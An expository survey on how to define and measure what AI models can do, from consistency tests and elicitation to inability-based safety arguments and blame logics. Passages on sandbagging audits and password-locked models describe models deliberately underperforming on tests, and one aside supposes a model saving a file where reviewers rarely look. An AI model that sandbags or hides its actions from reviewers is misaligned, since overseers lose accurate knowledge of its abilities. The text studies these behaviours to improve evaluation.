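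The tester keeps about 4.4% of the replies, and about 92% of those are right. Changing one of the numbers would remove very few more replies. A model that gets one in five plain sums right therefore passes a 90% threshold.

In this example the higher figure does reflect something about the model, because the right total is far more common than any single wrong one. Taking the most frequent of many replies would nearly always give the right answer, and Harding and Sharadin count the sampling method among the background conditions. But the filter selects consistent replies, whether or not they are correct. If every wrong reply to a given sum gave the same total, the score among the kept replies would be about 6%, down from the original 20%.

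Harding and Sharadin respond to the worry about inflation by saying that step 5 must account for how many outputs step 4 threw away. They advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and suggest looking at its internal states then. They also think it makes sense to report how often a model tries. With both numbers, a reader would see that the 92% applies to fewer than one reply in twenty.

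In the extreme case, a model replies "7" to every addition problem. Because its answer never changes with the numbers, it does not count as an attempt, so the tester discards every output and has nothing left to score. If we treat an "if–then" claim as true whenever its "if" part is false, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem does, then this model reliably succeeds whenever it tries, and so can add. Jaster more sensibly rules out this conclusion by requiring that the intention occur somewhere. The test protocol would need a similar requirement, such as a minimum number of attempts.

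The test also cannot separate two tasks that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. A model that has memorised all 8,100 two-digit sums passes it, as does one that uses the school method. Harding and Sharadin accept this, and think it fair to say that someone who had memorised every Ming vase could detect forgeries. Adding three-digit numbers would distinguish the two models, but that is a different task. Harding and Sharadin think researchers may have to intervene on a model's internal representations to test claims about how it gets its answers, such as whether it "genuinely" understands a sentence.

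The test is also hard to apply to some tasks. Almost any change to a sentence is relevant to translating it, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make.

### Models trained to refuse

Developers commonly fine-tune models on human judgements of which replies are better, partly to make them refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually doesn't change a model's underlying capabilities, only how often it tries to use them. Their evidence, which is indirect, is that the training changes the weights relatively little, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and some prompts get around it. On their account, a model can write hate speech if an unusual prompt gets it to do so, even if it otherwise refuses.

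Harding and Sharadin also consider training so effective that no prompt could make the model try. Most people would then say that the training had removed the ability, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, as in Lehrer's candy example. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether this conditional has a definite truth value, because their notion of trying is so thin. If it is true, they can adopt the fix from Mandelkern and his co-authors and require that some action leading to success be practically available.

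For a language model, they propose that an action is available to the degree that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. The model's options then depend on its weights, and testers can estimate how available each one is. This avoids the triviality result without limiting the model to what it usually does. But the probabilities still depend on the prompt, and someone has to decide how improbable an action must be before it counts as unavailable. A model that writes working malware once in a million requests hardly has that option on any one request, but it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a million independent requests.

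### Policies that take a goal as input

Some policies receive their goal as a separate input, so it doesn't have to be inferred from their output. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define competence for such policies. The goals are statements in temporal logic. A simple goal is to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of *n* simple ones, where *n* is called its depth. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by a fixed series of actions or find an engineer.

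Let π be the policy and ψ a goal. The policy is competent up to depth *n*, with failure rate δ, if for every goal of depth at most *n*

P(ψ | π given ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest probability of ψ that any policy could achieve.

This has the form of a conditional analysis, with "if it tried to achieve ψ" replaced by "if it received ψ as its goal". One fixed policy contains a different strategy for each goal, so it can have many abilities without its weights changing. To decide whether it can achieve ψ, we look only at the strategy it follows when given ψ, which avoids both the collapse and the triviality result.

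The theorem is that such a policy contains an approximate model of its environment. Let *p* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the policy alone, one can compute an estimate of *p* whose error is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when *n* is 50 and 0.024 when *n* is 1,000.

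The proof gives the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent will pull it a hundred times, and its first action commits it either to the goal that the door opens at most *r* times or to the goal that it opens more than *r* times. A competent agent usually picks the more likely goal. An observer can estimate how often the lever works by changing *r* and noting where the agent switches goals.

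The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent must see the full state and choose its actions deterministically, and the goals must have more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about the probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only at reaching a state on the next step. They also stress that the theorem shows the policy contains information about the probabilities, not that the agent uses it to plan.

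The definition has two gaps as an account of ability. First, it measures competence relative to the best possible policy. If no policy could achieve a goal more than 1% of the time, an agent that achieves it 0.9% of the time is competent with δ = 0.1, though few people would say that it can achieve the goal. Second, an agent can receive a goal without pursuing it. A language model trained to refuse receives the harmful goal in its prompt and does something else, so it has a high failure rate even if it could have achieved the goal. The definition therefore counts unwillingness as incompetence, which Harding and Sharadin's conditional was supposed to prevent.

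Real agents are also unlikely to satisfy the bound for every goal. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely on some goals. But the agents' average failure rate was low, and the method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that the difficulty is general for deterministic policies that respond only to the current state and the goal. If such a policy is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 it violates the bound on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. This is plausible because success probabilities multiply across steps. If an agent does 1% worse than the best policy on a step it must repeat 230 times, its overall success rate is less than a tenth of the best possible.

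Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent one transition at a time, using only goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition. With *n* = 50, δ = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, their error bound is about 0.044, compared with 0.11 from the earlier theorem. But their algorithm takes the true value of *p* as an input, so the tester must already know the part of the environment she is certifying the agent on.

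### Measuring how much of a capability a model uses

Several groups have tried to measure what a model does with its capabilities separately from the capabilities themselves. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (best score with the model's capabilities − random score).

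A model that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly. The best score in the formula is the highest score among all policies with the same relevant capabilities as the model. These policies form another strategy set between the trained policy alone and every possible policy.

To estimate it, the researchers split a task into parts and test the model on each. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks with the highest estimates. If towers averaged 15 cm with random choices, 17 cm for the simulated builder and 16 cm for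 the model, the model's goal-directedness would be 0.5.

Most of the models scored below 1 on some tasks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger job, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. All the models were from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave quite differently. The researchers also left out the reasoning models they tried, which often invented the environment's responses.

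Everitt and colleagues assume that a model does its best on the separate parts of a task. If it is careless there too, their method underestimates its capabilities and overestimates its goal-directedness. They also treat the parts as independent, although keeping track of several at once may be a separate capability.

Looking inside the network may help with this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that consistent failure may reflect a lack of capability instead of a lack of goal-directedness. Besides scoring behaviour, it uses probes to decode how the agent represents its surroundings and planned steps. Probes are small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Researchers can then ask whether an action made sense given what the agent represented. For example, an agent that walks into a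 wall because its internal map misplaces the wall differs from one that wanders despite having an accurate map.

A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that existing propensity scores often mix propensity with capability or refusal when the test situations vary in difficulty. The usual statistical models of test results also fit propensities poorly, because they assume that more ability always raises the chance of success. Many propensities have an ideal range, and a model does worse with too much or too little. For example, a model may be so cautious that it leaves answerable questions unanswered, or so bold that it makes up answers to unanswerable ones.

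*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives each test question such a band. If nothing else affects the result, a model should succeed when its propensity falls inside the band and fail otherwise. One of the propensities is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Taking propensities into account made a difference on two reading tests where half the questions can't be answered from the passage. A model that reads well can still fail those questions by answering when it should say that it doesn't know.

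Testers locate a model on the scale by using system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's text. The prompts push the model towards different levels from −3 to +3, and testers see which questions it then gets right. A propensity that a system prompt can shift is partly a background condition, so a score for the model alone needs a standard prompt, as the adding model's 20% does.

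## What elicitation shows about hidden and missing capabilities

Fine-tuning produces a new policy, so a success that comes only after fine-tuning does not strictly belong to the original model. Testers still use fine-tuning to find out what the original model could do, because a short training run often brings out a skill that prompting had not revealed, and the run seems too short to have taught it. However, it is hard to tell whether a given run revealed the skill or taught it.

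### Capable of whatever modest training brings out

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, and proposed a criterion that allows fine-tuning. On their account, a model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even a latent one. They give two conditions, either of which is enough:

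- Someone can make the model do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used, by editing the network, or by some other technique that harnesses latent capabilities instead of adding new ones.
- The model is capable of a second task, and we know that it has to do the first task in order to do the second.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" uses the criterion to argue that Codex did not always write the best code it could. Codex produced more bugs when its prompt contained subtle bugs than when its prompt contained good code, and the gap was wider in larger models.

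The first condition is partly circular, since applying it requires already knowing whether a technique harnesses a capability or adds one. Its only independent test is the amount of data, and that test is loose because pre-training uses so much text that a complete course in arithmetic would count as "far less".

The second condition requires knowing how the model does the second task. Suppose a tester cannot get a model to give sums but finds that it gives correct averages. Most people would average 23 and 34 by adding them and halving the total. But a model could start from 23 and add half the difference, 5.5, without computing 57. To rule this out, the tester would have to look inside the network.

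A model may also plan using knowledge that no prompt or fine-tuning can bring out in its replies. Similarly, cyclists steer towards the side on which they are falling, though many could not tell you so. A model might choose where to save a file partly because reviewers rarely look there, even though the part of the network that represents this fact has no usable connection to the part that answers questions about reviewers. A tester who asked the model directly, or trained it to answer, would wrongly conclude that it lacked the knowledge.

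One reply is that if a network can use a fact in its plans, a little training should be enough to connect that fact to its answers. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it in general. In any case, Chen and colleagues offer their conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a model that meets neither may still be capable of the task.

The criterion also credits a model with abilities that only some people can use. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, but a customer who reaches it through a company's server can usually only prompt it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives a narrower definition that fits the customer's situation. A model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to respond that way,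 where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not.

### Models known to have a hidden capability

When a search for capabilities in an ordinary model fails, nobody knows what it missed. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models whose hidden capabilities they could measure. These password-locked models perform well when the prompt contains a certain password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They measured each model's full performance with the password, then tried to recover it without the password.

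They did this for programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. Most of the models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter contains much less information than a worked solution.

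Training on demonstrations from one area also restored performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each area with its own password. This is good evidence that the training elicited skills rather than taught them, because solutions to programming problems don't contain the answers to mathematics problems.

Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model usually ended up better than the weaker model but well short of its own performance with the password, however many demonstrations it received. This is a problem for testing skills in which a model may surpass people, since nobody can write good demonstrations if it does.

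The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. This often worked for programming but worked badly for mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few successes to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden capabilities may be harder to find. Their models had recently trained on the strong behaviour, which may have made it easier to recover. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

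Models may also underperform deliberately during tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the performance of every model that the researchers had made to underperform, but also raised the scores of some ordinary models. A higher score after training shows that the earlier score underestimated what the model could do with a little help, but not whether the model had underperformed deliberately.

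*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares elicitation methods on four test models from *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues. All four are versions of the open-weight model Mistral. Two were password-locked, and a different technique, circuit-breaking, had suppressed the skill in the other two. The table gives some of the reported accuracies, in per cent. "Instruct" versions have had extra training to follow instructions. Attention heads are the units of a transformer that move information between tokens.

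| Elicitation method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Starting the reply for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training adjustments to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

None of these methods is best for all four models. The locked instruct model reached about 18% accuracy after fine-tuning, but more than 51% with five examples in the prompt instead. So fine-tuning can miss abilities that a simple prompt reveals, and its success in the 2024 experiments does not carry over to every model. Results also varied between runs of the same method, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points over five runs of full fine-tuning on the locked base model.

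### How much the training supplied

Another way to distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching it is to measure how much information training adds to the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* does this by limiting how many parameters training may change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

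At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits. An arbitrary answer key for a thousand four-option questions takes 2,000 bits, so those parameters could not store one, by the same counting argument that applies to short prompts. Ten thousand parameters could store many such keys, so counting alone doesn't show where the rest of the improvement came from.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information more directly. If a model gives the right answer a probability *p*, its surprise at that answer is −log₂ *p* bits. The researchers record the model's surprise at each training example just before it trains on that example. They then subtract the average surprise of the finished model at new examples, and add up the differences:

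EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − L(θ\*)]

Here EDL is the excess description length, *x*ᵢ is the *i*th question, *y*ᵢ is its answer, ℓ is the surprise, θᵢ₋₁ denotes the weights just before training on that example, and L(θ\*) is the finished model's average surprise on new examples.

In an invented example, two models each give the right total a probability of 0.2 before training and 0.95 after it, so its surprisal falls from 2.32 bits to 0.07. The first model makes the whole improvement after one example, so only that example adds to its total excess, which is 2.25 bits. The second improves steadily over a thousand examples, with surprisal averaging about 1.12 bits above its final level, so its total excess is about 1,120 bits. The second model therefore absorbed about 500 times as much information, even though the two have identical scores before and after training.

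If the training answers are random, the expected total is zero, because a model may memorise them all but gets no better at predicting new ones.

Donoway and colleagues explain how one example can have such a large effect. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can already give all three kinds of answer, one example is enough to show which kind the user wants.

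The framework predicts that when training elicits a skill, each further example contributes less than the one before. When training teaches a skill, the contribution per example may rise first, since the model has to see enough of the parts before it can combine them. Donoway and colleagues also taught a model a skill that the target task needed, such as multiplication, before training it on the task. This reduced the information it needed from that training by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The experiment is more convincing than a comparison of different tasks, because only the model's prior knowledge changed. *Bits That Count*, also from 2026, reports the same pattern across several model families and tasks including arithmetic and reading comprehension. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance.

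Model size also matters. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning models on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. A model with 32 billion parameters recovered substantial reasoning performance, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. If the solutions had contained the whole skill, the smaller models should have gained more. The result supports elicitation but doesn't prove it, because larger models may learn more from the same data.

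These measurements suggest a strategy set Σ for a trained network, containing the policies that training can reach from the current one while supplying at most *b* bits. This set depends on the weights, as it should, but it measures change by the network's predictions, because a large change in the weights may leave every output the same. Someone still has to choose *b*, and there is no natural boundary between 2 bits and 1,120. The number of bits supplied also depends on the training algorithm, and it can be the same for a model that memorises useful patterns as for one that learns a general method.

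### Success within k attempts

Testers can also look for rare successes by letting the model try repeatedly, without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues count a programming problem as solved within *k* attempts (pass@*k*) if at least one of *k* programs passes all the problem's tests.

When asked plainly, the adding model gives the right total 20% of the time. If its attempts are independent and every sum is equally hard for it, all ten attempts fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so it has about an 89% chance of at least one success in ten.

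This calculation fails if 20% is an average over easy and hard sums. If the model always gets one sum in five right and never gets the others, its score within ten attempts is still 20%. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the figure separately for each problem. They generate *n* programs, count the number *c* that pass, and compute

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible selections of *k* programs that contain no success.

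On a set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Its chance of success varied greatly between problems. On three that the paper prints, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At a probability of 0.005, a hundred attempts still have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

A user benefits from the extra attempts only if she can tell which one succeeded. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and solved 77.5% at least once in a hundred attempts. When the researchers instead picked the attempt with the highest average token probability, it solved only 44.5%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the tests that identified a working program.

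Given enough attempts, a model that guesses can succeed as often as one that has the skill. A model that picks a total at random from the 179 possible ones has about an 89% chance of hitting the right one within 400 attempts, the same chance the adding model has within ten. The right number of attempts, *k*, depends on the purpose. It is one for someone who relies on the first reply, but it may be very large for an attacker who needs only one working program and can test each candidate.

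### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The choice of *k* is central to a dispute about how models learn to reason. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether this teaches models new ways to reason, as many people had assumed. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

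The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when *k* was large. The base models could also already generate the reasoning that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. But distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

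An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose reinforcement learning makes the adding model right 90% of the time on three-fifths of sums but never on the rest.

| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 89% |
| After training | 54% | 60% |

The training made the model more reliable on most sums but unable to solve the others. Whether it is now better at adding depends on how many attempts it gets.

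One objection to the conclusion is that a model can succeed by luck when *k* is large. Many mathematics tests ask for a short number, and a base model may reach the right one through bad reasoning. A fairer test would check the reasoning too. The objection is weaker for programming, because a program that passes thorough tests is rarely a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there.

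Another objection is that reasoning can be "already included" in the base model in a trivial sense. If every token has a probability above zero, every text short enough to write is included, and the base model's score approaches 100% as *k* grows without limit. The claim is informative only when *k* is a number of attempts that someone could actually make. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. Because the probabilities multiply, it would need about 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises the chance at each step to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. Nobody could have got the solution from the base model in practice, even if one describes the training as making an existing ability reliable.

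If "can" means succeeding with high probability in one attempt, reinforcement learning clearly adds abilities, because it raises that probability. We do not yet know whether trained models also solve problems that their base models fail in any feasible number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found little sign of this, but the models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and their results do not limit what longer training could achieve. A model that has mastered easier problems may begin to succeed occasionally on harder ones, and training can then reward those successes. Excess description length cannot yet resolve the question, because Donoway and colleagues have developed it only for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on given answers.

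### From success rates to ability claims

A success rate on one test says little about what a model can do elsewhere. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, summarises many results as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. One can estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

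where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose *h* is one hour and β is 1. The model then succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person an hour and 80% of those that take 15 minutes, and it reaches 99% only on those that take about 36 seconds. The claim that the model can do hour-long tasks is therefore true if "can" means succeeding half the time, but false if it means succeeding nine times in ten.

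*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the length of task AI systems can carry out on their own was doubling every seven months. This length, or time horizon, depends on the background conditions. Redwood Research's figure of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 applies when the model must answer immediately, and does not show how long a task it can finish when it may reason and use tools.

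Task length is a crude measure of difficulty, because an hour of proofreading and an hour of algebra require different skills. ADeLe, a method that a team led by the University of Cambridge published in *Nature* in April 2026, instead scores each task on 18 scales, including how much attention and reasoning it demands and how unusual it is (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026). A model's results on enough of these tasks form an ability profile, which the researchers use to predict whether the model will succeed at a task it has never seen.

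They found that many existing tests measure abilities they were not designed to measure. They also argue that studies disagree about whether AI can reason because some tests require only basic problem-solving, while others require advanced logic and specialist knowledge.

Such a profile is more informative than a success rate under one prompt because its predictions can turn out wrong. It still describes the model under particular conditions. The adding model would probably have a better profile when asked for written steps than when asked plainly.

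Inferring abilities from test scores can also confuse capability with model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) shows that two common methods find a dominant "capability" that largely follows the number of parameters in each model. A method that separated size from capability better predicted scores on unfamiliar tests.

### One success and many failures

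A model can do a task if some strategy in Σ works, so a single genuine example can establish that it can. To show that it can't, a tester has to rule out every strategy in Σ. She can try them all if Σ contains three prompts, but not if it contains every prompt of 20 tokens. In that case, her failures show only that the prompts she tried don't work.

A single success shows that a model can produce an output, but it doesn't establish a skill. Summerfield and colleagues recall attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and observers took this as evidence that she was combining words, but the researchers had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been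 giving cues without realising it. A tester who rewrites a prompt until the model succeeds may also be giving it cues unknowingly. Showing a skill requires repeated successes on new questions, with the prompt fixed beforehand.

Single failures are also poor evidence about where a model's ability ends. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how long a sequence a model could count correctly, testing each length once from the shortest upwards. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model gave an exact answer at some length beyond its first mistake, so that mistake was usually a slip. The first mistake also came at a longer length when the researchers tested fewer lengths, because there were fewer chances to slip.

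The paper instead looks for the length that best separates a stretch of high success rates from a stretch of low ones. Testing fewer lengths typically moved this boundary by one or two places, while the first mistake typically moved by four places, and by twelve on average.

A long run of failures puts a likely upper limit on a model's success rate under the same conditions. If a model has failed all of *n* independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 failures the limit is 1%, which would still allow ten thousand successes in a million requests. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million failures. A different prompt can also have a much higher success rate, as the adding model's three prompts show.

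### Safety arguments from inability

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This argument assumes that the developer's tests would have revealed the dangerous capability if the model had it.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when that premise holds. It describes two common methods, which are prompting a "helpful-only" model that has not learned to refuse requests and fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task. When the concern is what people will get a model to do, the essay compares the labour and skill that go into testing with what users will bring. If thousands of users will spend months looking for prompts, a small team's failure after a week is weak evidence that the users will fail too. The comparison has to be repeated when people discover better ways of using the model.

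Password-locked models can provide some support for the premise. If a testing method recovers capabilities that researchers hid on purpose, that is a reason to trust it when it finds nothing. But it may still miss capabilities hidden in other ways, or ones for which nobody can write good demonstrations.

A safety judgement based on limited capability can become false when a new model arrives or someone finds a better way to use the old one. Safeguards and good training protect people unless they fail, but ordinary progress can remove an inability. It is therefore important to record the evidence for each claim of inability and when that evidence was collected.

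### A logic that learns from evidence

*Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (Troquard 2021) proposes a logic for keeping such records. It describes what an agent is *deemed* able to do given the evidence so far, so it doesn't need a repertoire. ATL, by contrast, derives abilities from a complete description of the game.

His example is a service that finds rare books. A client wants two copies of *Robinson Crusoe*, and three sellers each list one. The manager orders from the first two, but the second seller turns out to have no stock, because it buys from the third, which has temporarily closed. The manager's only evidence of what the sellers could do was their listings, which were wrong.

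The logic has three operators for each agent or group. CAN φ means that the agent is deemed able to bring about φ, CONF φ that the current situation confirms this ability, and DISC φ that the current situation disconfirms it. Three of the principles are:

- CONF φ → CAN φ: an agent with a confirmed ability is deemed able.
- DISC φ → ¬CAN φ: an agent with a disconfirmed ability is not deemed able.
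- CAN φ → (CAN φ) W (DISC φ): an agent that is deemed able remains so until a disconfirmation, or forever if none comes.

Similarly, an agent that is not deemed able stays that way until a confirmation occurs. An agent is deemed able only if a confirmation occurs now, or one occurred in the past and the agent has been deemed able ever since.

The logic suits trained networks in some ways. It allows for people learning from experience what a model can do, often after its release. It also applies to groups, so people can record that a model and a skilled user together are deemed able to do something while the model alone is not.

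The simplest way of applying the logic gives bad results, though. If we treat every right answer from the adding model as a confirmation and every wrong one as a disconfirmation, the model counts as able to add exactly when its latest answer was right, which is about a fifth of the time when it is asked plainly. The logic gives one failure as much weight as one success, so it doesn't capture the asymmetry between them.

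This problem can be fixed because Troquard lets the modeller decide what counts as a confirmation or disconfirmation. For a confirmation, a tester could require 90% accuracy on a fresh set of sums under at least one permitted prompt. Ordinary failures would then not count as disconfirmations, but a proof that no permitted prompt works would. The tester could also treat a fine-tuned model as a new agent with its own record. The tester would then make all the difficult decisions about prompts and thresholds when defining a confirmation, and the logic is used to derive their consequences.

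For dangerous capabilities, the starting point is also a concern. A model that nobody has tested has no confirmations, so it is not deemed able to do anything. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence of safety. The language can express the difference, because it has an operator P for "at some time in the past":

¬CAN φ ∧ ¬DISC φ ∧ ¬P DISC φ

This means the agent is not deemed able to bring about φ, but nothing has ever disconfirmed the ability. A safety record should keep such cases separate from those with good evidence of inability.

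The core logic also supports few conclusions beyond the evidence. Troquard's basic principles don't include Coalition Logic's monotonicity rule, so even if tests confirm that a model can write a program that is both correct and fast, it doesn't follow in the logic that the model can write a correct one. A modeller can add such rules, but predicting success on a new kind of task requires something like an ability profile or an understanding of how the network works.

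## Whether a policy could have ensured a different outcome

After something goes wrong, people often ask whether the system involved could have prevented it. The question concerns an ability at a past moment, but most of the evidence comes from tests that someone runs later. Let φ be the outcome and *a* the agent. The claim that *a* could have ensured otherwise has two parts:

1. φ happened.
2. At a certain earlier moment, Σ contained a strategy for *a* under which φ would have been false, whatever everyone else did from then on.

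In ATL terms, the second part means that ⟨⟨a⟩⟩¬φ was true in the game's state at that moment. The claim is incomplete unless it specifies both the moment and Σ. A driver whose car is already skidding may be unable to avoid a crash that she could have avoided a minute earlier by slowing down.

### Blameworthiness in one round

*Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) presents a logic for single-round games in which a player is to blame for an outcome if they could have prevented it. In its example, a gun owner leaves his gun within reach of a small child, who accidentally shoots and kills another child. The owner did not make the death certain, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away.

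A play of the game consists of everyone's actions together with an outcome. The same actions may lead to more than one outcome, so the example has three plays: (lock away, alive), (leave out, alive) and (leave out, dead). The formula Nφ means that φ is true in every play. The formula B*_C*φ means that the coalition C is "blamable" for φ. It is true in a play if

- φ is true in that play, and
- C's members have a combination of actions such that φ is false in every play where they use it.

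In the play (leave out, dead), the owner is blamable for the death because he locks the gun away in only one play, and the child lives in that play.

"Blamable" is a technical term here. A surgeon who could have prevented a scar by not operating is blamable for the scar, even if the operation saved the patient's life. The formula leaves out other things that moral blame depends on, such as the agent's reasons and what else was at stake.

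The logic is complete, so its axioms and rules are enough to derive every formula that is true in all such games. Some axioms give N the usual properties of necessity, and the others concern blame. In the table, N̄ means "in at least one play".

| Principle | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | B*_C*φ → φ | A coalition is blamable only for what happened. |
| None to blame | ¬B*_∅*φ | The empty coalition is never blamable. |
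| Monotonicity | B*_C*φ → B*_D*φ, if D contains C | Adding members never removes blame. |
| Fairness | B*_C*φ → N(φ → B*_C*φ) | A coalition blamable for φ in one play is blamable in every play where φ is true. |
| Blame for cause | N(φ → ψ) → (B*_C*ψ → (φ → B*_C*φ)) | If φ never happens without ψ, a coalition blamable for ψ is also blamable for φ when φ happens. |
| Joint responsibility | (N̄B*_C*φ ∧ N̄B*_D*ψ) → ((φ ∨ ψ) → B*_C∪D*(φ ∨ ψ)), if C and D share no members | If C could be blamable for φ and D for ψ, together they are blamable when either happens. |

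Fairness holds because C's power to prevent φ is a property of the game, so it is the same in every play. Joint responsibility applies superadditivity to what coalitions could have done: if C could have prevented φ and D could have prevented ψ, then C and D could have prevented both by acting together.

Blame for cause holds because anyone who can prevent ψ can also prevent anything that never happens without ψ. One odd result is that if it was raining when the child died, the owner is blamable for the fact that the child died and it was raining, although he had no influence on the weather.

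### Knowing how to prevent it

In *Blameworthiness in Games with Imperfect Information* (2018), Naumov and Tao consider a driver who, unlike the gun owner, doesn't know which action would prevent the harm. A truck with failed brakes is approaching a junction, and the driver of a car can see that it isn't slowing down. Whether she should speed up or slow down to avoid a collision depends on the truck's exact speed, which she doesn't know. She picks the wrong one. Under the first definition she is blamable, because the other choice would have prevented the collision.

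The revised definition adds a set of initial states, some of which an agent cannot tell apart. C is blamable for φ only if one combination of its actions would have prevented φ from every initial state it could not tell apart from the actual one. This applies the know-how reading of ability to the past. The driver is no longer blamable, because each of her actions fails at one of the possible speeds. A self-driving car that receives the truck's speed by radio and then makes the wrong choice is blamable.

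Naumov and Tao compare the driver's case to strict liability in law, where someone performs a guilty act without a guilty mind. In the revised logic, blame always comes with advance knowledge:

B*_C*φ → K*_C*(φ → B*_C*φ)

Here K*_C* stands for what C's members knew between them before they acted. If C is blamable for φ, they already knew that C would be blamable if φ happened.

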